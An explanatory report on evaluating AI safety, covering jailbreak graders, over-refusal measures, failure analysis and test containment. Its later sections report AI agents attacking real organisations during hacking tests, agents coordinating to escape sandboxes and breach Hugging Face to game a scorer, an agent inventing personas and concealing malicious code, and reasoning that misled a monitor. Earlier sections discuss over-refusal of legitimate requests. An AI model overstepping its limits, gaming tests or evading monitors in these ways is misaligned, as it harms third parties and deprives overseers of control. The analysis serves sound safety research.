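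In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested nine language models for jailbreaks with 25 cases, using a language model as the grader. They reported that the grader was 92% accurate. More developers should publish a figure like this, but accuracy alone can mislead. If only 2% of attacks succeed, a grader that calls every response safe is 98% accurate but catches none of them. Lempinen and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of real jailbreaks that the grader caught with the share of flagged responses that were real jailbreaks. A grader that flagged nothing couldn't achieve that score. Still, an error rate of 8% is 2 cases in 25, so a gap of two cases between models is weak evidence that one resists jailbreaks better.

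OpenAI measured the recall (sensitivity) of the system that monitors GPT-5.6's conversations. On difficult examples that experts had checked, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Recall doesn't measure how often the system flags harmless conversations, which would matter to a biologist using the model.

Human graders make mistakes too. For its leaderboard, Scale Labs had a second person review every rating, and it classed an answer as seriously harmful only if three specialists independently agreed. That rule prevents false alarms but misses some real failures. If each specialist recognises 90% of the serious cases and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will agree on only about 73%.

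Correcting the grading can change a result considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time after one try and 63% after 100. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 gave a figure of 16.5% after 100 tries for Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark. Anthropic and Gray Swan had by then corrected grading errors. Anthropic had also stopped reporting attacks by the user and included only those hidden in outside material, so the two figures may not cover the same attacks, and it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the grading.

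### Reading refusals beside over-refusals

An agent could bring its attack success rate down to 0% by refusing every refund, so the shop also uses its matched legitimate cases to measure the over-refusal rate. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, likewise pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Scale Labs publishes a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model, and lower is better for both. A model that scores high on both gives dangerous answers and refuses harmless requests, so it is probably reacting to something other than the danger.

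The weight to give each rate depends on how many requests are abusive and how much harm each successful attack can do. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund claims at the shop are dishonest. A stricter agent cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 1% to 3%. Per 1,000 claims, it prevents one undeserved refund and wrongly refuses about 20 more honest customers. This is a bad trade for refunds of $85, but it might be a good one if each successful attack could help someone make a weapon.

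The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests the team chooses. In Anthropic's standard test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of them and Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%. Anthropic then wrote a harder set in English, in which people gave long explanations for innocent questions. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%, so a team that had run only the standard test would have picked the wrong model for users like these. In one of Anthropic's examples, a medical student describes her hospital placement at length and asks which symptoms doctors look for after a chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a sign that she might be lying.

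An average over several languages can also hide differences in how often a model refuses harmless requests. In the standard test, Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English but 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi. Differences in safety don't justify this gap, because the model gave harmless answers to more than 99% of forbidden requests in each of the seven languages.

Developers often have to choose between refusing more harmful requests and refusing fewer legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. Sometimes a new model improves on both measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. This is a Pareto improvement, in which at least one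 thing gets better and nothing gets worse. It is much stronger evidence of progress than a higher refusal rate alone, because a developer can't achieve it just by making the model more cautious.

### How bad is each success?

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. Suppose one version of the refund agent pays 8 dishonest customers in 200 attempts, $10 each time, and another pays 2 in 200, $95 each time. The second version's success rate is a quarter of the first's, but it costs the shop $190 instead of $80. If either version had also disclosed a customer's address, the shop would have to report that separately.

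Scale Labs divided harmful answers into low and high harm and ranked models only on the high-harm answers. For example, writing a phishing email counted as low harm, while malicious code for a specific attack could count as high. People will disagree about where to divide the two, but developers who publish their criteria let readers see which failures affect the score.

Severity also differs from usefulness to the attacker. Under Scale Labs' rules, instructions for a crime could count as harmful without being fully accurate. That makes sense for testing whether a model will help, but a criminal gains little from instructions that don't work. A jailbreak can also make a model less capable, so that it agrees to every request but carries it out badly. This is why OpenAI counted the hacking tasks that GPT-5.6 completed under a jailbreak, not those it agreed to attempt.

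Automated graders can account for some of this if people specify what to check for. For each prompt in *FORTRESS*, experts wrote four to seven questions about what would make an answer harmful. A grader checking whether a reply supplies a particular missing step is less likely to be misled by an alarming tone, or by a polite refusal followed by the answer.

The attacker's effort matters as well. A $20 refund that takes ten hours of argument isn't worth the customer's time. If the trick works in one short message that she can post online, the shop has a serious problem even though the refund is the same size. A useful report therefore gives the time, skill and number of tries behind each success, along with the success rate.

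### Reading the GPT-5.6 scores

In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 on challenging prompts, for example, each score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow, so higher is better. Terra and Luna are smaller models in the same family as Sol.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
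| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Sexual content | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The most obvious change is in gore, where the score fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for Sol, meaning the share of responses that broke the policy rose from 20% to about 29%. A simple average of the eight categories would hide this change. It falls only from 0.931 to 0.930 because improvements in extremism, self-harm and sexual content involving minors almost offset the drop in gore.

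OpenAI built the test from conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and ran it without its other safeguards. The result therefore doesn't mean that 29% of Sol's answers about violence are unacceptable. OpenAI estimates rates in ordinary use by a separate method.

The fall may also be partly chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in each category, but the gore scores of all seven models it tested are consistent with a set of 65. If so, GPT-5.5 gave 52 acceptable responses and Sol gave 46. If the two models were equally good and were tested on separate samples of 65, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. OpenAI could give a firmer answer by comparing the two models' responses to each prompt, since changes in the same direction would be harder to attribute to chance.

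The smaller models' results make chance a less likely explanation. Terra and Luna would have given 39 and 38 acceptable responses, and all three GPT-5.6 models scored below all four older ones, so something in the family probably changed. If anything, the choice of prompts makes the result more worrying. GPT-5.6 did worse even though a test built from older models' failures tends to favor a new model, which may fail on different prompts.

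It is less clear how much harm the change does. OpenAI's gore category covers graphic or gratuitously bloody content. Help with real violence comes under violent illicit behaviour, where Sol scored almost the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also restricts gore further for users it believes are under 18. A reader who cared most about weapons or child abuse could reasonably prefer Sol to GPT-5.5, even though Sol's gore score is the worst in the table.

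The jailbreak test of GPT-5.6 uses a stricter score. The attackers adapt over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and the grader considers whether a response would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI reports the "worst-case defender success rate" for different numbers of attempts. According to its report on GPT-6 Astra, the model succeeds over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

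The earlier formula also gives the chance that a model resists every attempt. A model with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt would score 99% at one attempt, 90% at ten and 37% at a hundred. A curve of these scores is more informative than a single average, because readers can look up the number of attempts that fits their own threat model. OpenAI used an average for one of Astra's tests of planted instructions, where the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attack independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

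Worst-case scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model has about a 40% chance of failing in 50 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to perform correctly in every attempt, so it expects scores to vary more with more attempts. It found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

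## How are observed failures analysed?

A developer can use an attack success rate to see how often a system fails, but not to decide what to fix. To decide that, an analyst reproduces a failure, reads its full record, looks for the first step that went wrong, and works out which part of the system was at fault. She then changes one thing and reruns the case to test her explanation. If it holds up, she estimates how common the failure is, labels it, and writes a regression test.

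### One undeserved refund

Suppose the online shop is testing its refund agent with simulated customers. One of them writes on a Tuesday evening that her $85 parcel, due the week before, never came. She adds a long story about a neighbour who steals parcels. The agent refunds her, although the courier had delivered the parcel that afternoon.

The analyst first checks whether the failure was a fluke. She restores the conversation to the point just before the agent decided whether to pay and reruns it 50 times from there. The agent pays in 41 of the reruns.

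She then reads the full record, including the tool calls. Before paying, the agent wrote out its reasoning, as many current models do, and called the customer's story detailed and believable. But it had also looked up the order, and the tool had returned the status from Monday night, when the parcel was still missing.

The refund is the most visible mistake, but it came last and may have been a sensible response to an earlier one. The first mistake may have been the agent believing the story about the neighbour. Or the tool may already have returned an old record, in which case the agent would have paid anyone who asked. To find out which it was, the analyst changes the record and the story one at a time and runs each version 50 times. The results here are invented.

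| Version | Customer's story | Delivery record | Refunds in 50 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Thieving neighbour | Out of date | 41 |
| Record corrected | Thieving neighbour | Delivered on Tuesday | 2 |
| Story removed | "My parcel hasn't come" | Out of date | 40 |

Correcting the old record almost eliminates the refunds, and removing the story makes no real difference, so the old record was the cause. If each change had cut the refunds on its own, the mistake would have required both the story and the old record, and the shop could have addressed either one.

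She still has to find out where the old record came from. The testers invented this order, and if they forgot to update it, the fault is in the test environment and no real customer would encounter it. The shop's engineers check the live tool and find that it copies the courier's data only once a night, so the fault exists there too. With different evidence, she might have traced the failure to the model if it had ignored a correct record, to a safeguard if the payment software had failed to require proof, or to the grader if the parcel really was lost and the shop owed the refund.

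To estimate how common the failure will be, she looks at old claims for missing parcels. In 6% of them, the courier had delivered the parcel since the last nightly update. If the agent pays 82% of those claims, about 5% of all claims for missing parcels will end in an undeserved refund. Many of those customers will be honest people who wrote before checking the doorstep. She labels the failure "undeserved refund, out-of-date data", and the shop connects the tool to the courier's live records.

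### Faults that look like the model's

A low score can have little to do with a model's ability to solve the problems in a test. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a system in which several language-model agents work together, when it ran on a fairly small model. In 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems, the system never reached a final answer because the model didn't produce text in the format that the software required. A team that saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's mathematics.

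Changing the test can also change the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update to a tool that uses one AI model to test another in invented scenarios. After Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, rather than behaved better. The new scenarios introduced these opportunities later and surrounded them with mundane material.

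Finding the first wrong step is harder when several agents pass work to one another. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read the logs of failed runs and named the agent most responsible and the step where it went wrong. They marked the judgements they were unsure of, settled those together, and then checked one another's work. This reading is hard to automate. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message. It also gave three AI models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure, and the models still disagreed about the causes.

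### How researchers sort failures into types

A team with hundreds of failures needs a set of labels to count how often each kind occurs. To build this taxonomy, researchers typically read a sample of failed runs, describe each failure in their own words, group similar descriptions and define each group. Several people then label more runs independently, using only the definitions. If they disagree, the researchers clarify the definitions and repeat the labelling.

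The best-known example for systems of several agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from 150 traces, the full records of runs. The published dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven software frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- System design, such as an agent that ignores the instructions for its task.
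- Misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores another's input or presses on when it should have asked for clarification.
- Task verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that these categories correspond to three places where people can add checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding when the work is finished. Like STPA, the paper allows for accidents in which no component has failed.

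Labels are only useful if different people would apply them the same way. The percentage of cases on which two people agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two of the shop's employees sort the same 100 undeserved refunds into "believed a lie" and "out-of-date data". They agree on 84, and each chooses "believed a lie" 80 times. They would have agreed on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.84.

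*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the experts reached a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model had 94% accuracy against the experts and a kappa of 0.77, which is good but less consistent than the experts were. Some judgements are much harder. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents' work was "grounded" and reached only 0.398 on a version of kappa for larger groups. Grounding failures included incomplete information and assumptions that no agent had checked.

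High agreement on a label doesn't show that the label names a cause of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. Agents often repeated steps in both, but approving an incorrect result distinguished the failed runs from the successful ones. A team that labelled only its failures could have wasted a lot of effort on reducing repetition. Many studies label only failures, including *Ask Your Advisor*, which also notes that comparing systems this way is a problem because agents that never communicate can't have communication failures.

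Some failures fit no existing label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that jointly estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents drifted towards a midpoint between their views, a failure that matched no single MAST entry.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy of failures for agents that deliberate over several rounds. It allows several labels for each failure because causes interact. This is more realistic than using one label, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. The paper covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. It also warns that people could use such a taxonomy to add superficial monitoring that makes an unreliable system look trustworthy.

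### Anthropic's search for failures it had missed

A failure can be analysed only once somebody has noticed it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. Staff began on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

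All of the runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic didn't tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

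The first search missed a fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a break-in from January among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed these more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Anthropic published the results on 9 September.

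| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early on | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag on its target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and took users' data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
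| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a real company's system nearby on the network | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

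### Why the first diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in a way its developer didn't intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they had been misled about where they were.

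By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement. It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause and believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But it now also blamed the models for "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task.

Much of the evidence came from reruns, in which Anthropic cut a transcript off at an important moment, edited what the model could see, and let it continue many times. For Opus 4.7, the two competing explanations were that the model didn't realise its target was real and that it thought it had permission. It attacked or browsed the real company's system in about 69% of reruns of the original transcript. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company was several years old. A notice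 on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban in the user's message reduced it to zero. The model's mistake was therefore to think it had permission. The published percentages fit 48 reruns of each version, so the difference between 69% and 67% would be a single rerun.

The reruns also undermined the most encouraging result from July. The internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic cited as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped eventually if each decision was a new chance to reconsider, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it was. A team that sees a model behave well once should find out how often that happens, just as it should after a single failure.

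Other reruns suggested practical fixes. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue what it was doing.

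Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training progressed. It also compared Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midpoint on more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, including impossible tasks that reward it for accepting failure. That version's reasoning was less biased, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it thought they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake.

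Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders for this analysis and could not check all of their decisions by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between different versions of a transcript, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient on one version will usually be so on the others.

### What a search of transcripts can miss

Anthropic's first search missed an incident because the transcript wasn't in the set it examined. The second search covered a much larger set, but its first stage filtered narrowly for signs of internet access. If a model did something harmful, such as deleting a colleague's files on an internal server, without leaving an obvious sign of internet access, the filter could have discarded the transcript before Claude saw it. Anthropic also reports only that it found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, so there may have been less severe ones.

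Finding the four known incidents again is a weak check on the second search. A search with a 47% chance of catching each one would still catch all four about 5% of the time. These four were also probably easier to catch than an unknown incident, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

A search can also fail because nobody kept the right records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use only, that switched off the blocking and logging of flagged requests on platforms used by about 50,000 people. An analyst searching the records of flagged requests would have found nothing from these platforms and would have had to search the raw transcripts instead.

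Outside investigators may notice things that a company overlooks. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or review it closely. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's November report on Anthropic, which covered the company's use of AI in its own research, was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

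### Is a model's stated reasoning good evidence?

Anthropic's first diagnosis relied on what the models wrote while working. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the model believed it was in one. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

A test by Anthropic gave good reason to doubt Mythos 5's account. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while working on the task.

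The reruns cast more doubt on Mythos 5's account. Anthropic inserted evidence that the internet was real just before the point where the model had committed itself to publishing the malicious package. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without it. If a belief that the target was simulated had been driving its behaviour, that 45% should have fallen. The model abandoned its original route every time only when it was told outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

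Questioning the models afterwards was inconclusive because their answers depended on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when asked normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company, but it always conceded that it had none when Anthropic asked who had granted it.

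Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity directly. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description implying that the model had registered the environment as real. This tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

A model's stated reasoning can still be useful. Opus 4.7 wrote that the real company was part of the exercise, and the reruns confirmed that its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses an AI model to read transcripts, caught the internal model's break-in only because the internal model had noticed the harm and written about it. With Mythos 5, however, the same monitor flagged about 50% of actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning but only about 1% when it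 could, because the reasoning had convinced it that nothing was real.

Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a good reason to read them first, but the reruns provide stronger evidence of cause. Analysts should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing whatever it refers to. The refund agent's reasoning pointed to the story about the neighbour, which turned out not to matter. In a case from OpenAI, an agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages applied to the alerts too. An analyst could test that explanation by deleting the request and checking whether the agent still disables the alerts.

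Reruns have weaknesses too. An edited transcript may contain details that no real system would produce. It also usually includes the harmful actions the model has already taken, which can make the model more likely to continue acting harmfully.

### Turning a failure into a fixed test

Once the shop has fixed its look-up tool, it needs a regression test. The test should create an order, mark it as delivered an hour before the customer writes, and let the agent look it up. Replaying the original conversation would also replay the old delivery record, so the agent would keep paying however good the new tool was. The shop also needs a matched legitimate case, in which the parcel really is lost. If the agent makes no undeserved refunds in 50 runs of the delivered-parcel case, the true rate for that case is probably below 6%.

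OpenAI uses AI agents to find failures worth turning into tests. These auditing agents get a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. They can alter the task or its environment, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's login details to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, making up replacement records without telling the user, and trying to leave their restricted environment to recover lost data.

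As with red-teaming, how often such a search succeeds doesn't reliably show how often the model fails. When an auditing agent finds a failure that OpenAI's existing tests don't cover, OpenAI validates the finding, then builds a fixed set of tasks with defined grading criteria. It runs these on successive models to see whether the failure has become rarer and whether a proposed fix works. The tests described in its reports on GPT-6.2 cover agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

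OpenAI also compares models on a fixed set of real conversations with identifying details removed. Each model continues a conversation from the same point, and another language model simulates the responses of any tools it uses. The conversations include complicated requests that a tester might not think to write, but inconsistent responses can reveal that a tool is simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a scenario, in which an automated auditor plays out a broken capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a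 fixed environment would produce, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

A test that every model passes may be unable to detect the failure. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried it out. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs, so the test can detect at least some models that would attempt it. The shop can check its regression test the same way, by running it once with the old nightly tool to confirm that the test fails.

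## How can tests run without causing harm?

Testing an AI system can hurt people. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, give it tools so that the results are realistic, and ask it for harmful output. These steps make a test more informative but also make an accident more serious.

Even the online shop's test carries some risk. Its testers run the refund agent in a copy of the system that can't move real money, but the agent also sends emails. If a tester invents a customer whose email address happens to belong to a real person, that person may receive a promise of $85. If the copy still uses the live order records, a planted instruction that works could make the agent disclose a real customer's home address. The shop can prevent both accidents by filling the copy with invented orders and sending all email from the copy to a mailbox the shop owns. A hacking test is harder to contain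 because it tests the ability to get past barriers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it did most of the damage.

ExploitGym is a test with 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack, then retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products to find out the most that the models could do.

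Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server. OpenAI meant these controls to stop agents from making unauthorised connections or visiting prohibited sites, and to let staff see what the agents did on the network. However, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and this arrangement gave them a shared server.

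The first warning signs appeared two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't open the online files its task required, so it tried to break through the server to reach the internet. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

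On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the server and using it to move around the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents made it unavailable. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

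By 8 July, agents were online again and had a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded data to start running their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages.

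Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until 20 July, while it was investigating an alarm about a break-in to its systems.

### What the agents were trying to get

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days in total. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

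OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by a forbidden method. They aimed to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face.

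METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Acting on either motive is cheating, and METR found the two hard to tell apart in many cases. The difference still matters for test design, because most of these agents would still have had a reason to attack if the answers had been better protected.

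Broken tasks were part of the problem. OpenAI's tests contain 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back in small ways, such as one that vetoed another's plan to email a researcher to ask for access to his data. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that had considered it.

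METR's findings about motives are less certain than its account of events. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read and classify the transcripts, and didn't have time to check the classifications of motives carefully. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also couldn't rerun the research model to test its stated motives, as Anthropic had done with its own models after its incidents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

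But the agents' behaviour supports METR's conclusion. Some agents set traps that would report to the board when the scorer ran, which was after those agents' work had ended. The traps could not help these agents, and they put the agents' own results at risk.

### A test with internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident about two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

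In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

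Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

No agent escaped or tried to escape the sandbox in AISI's test. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but AISI had set up few safeguards to protect everyone else on the internet from the agents.

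In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had also never told them to leave real people alone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute's technical report discusses the lack of explicit limits on internet use as a possible contributing factor.

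### What testers have changed

Since these incidents, OpenAI and AISI have tightened isolation. OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the larger group of machines. It is also restricting or replacing shared services like the package server. AISI requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is limiting what agents can reach.

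Isolation may make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the model can't download ordinary hacking tools. Testers can load the tools they expect it to need in advance, but they won't think of everything.

Both organisations are also adding live monitoring. AISI's incident began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring raised an alarm only on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through a network that hides the source of traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm. Live monitoring of the test itself might have detected the incident three days earlier.

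OpenAI is expanding its use of AI models that read agents' reasoning and actions and notify staff of anything suspicious, ideally within 30 minutes. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the attack, which makes it easier to catch.

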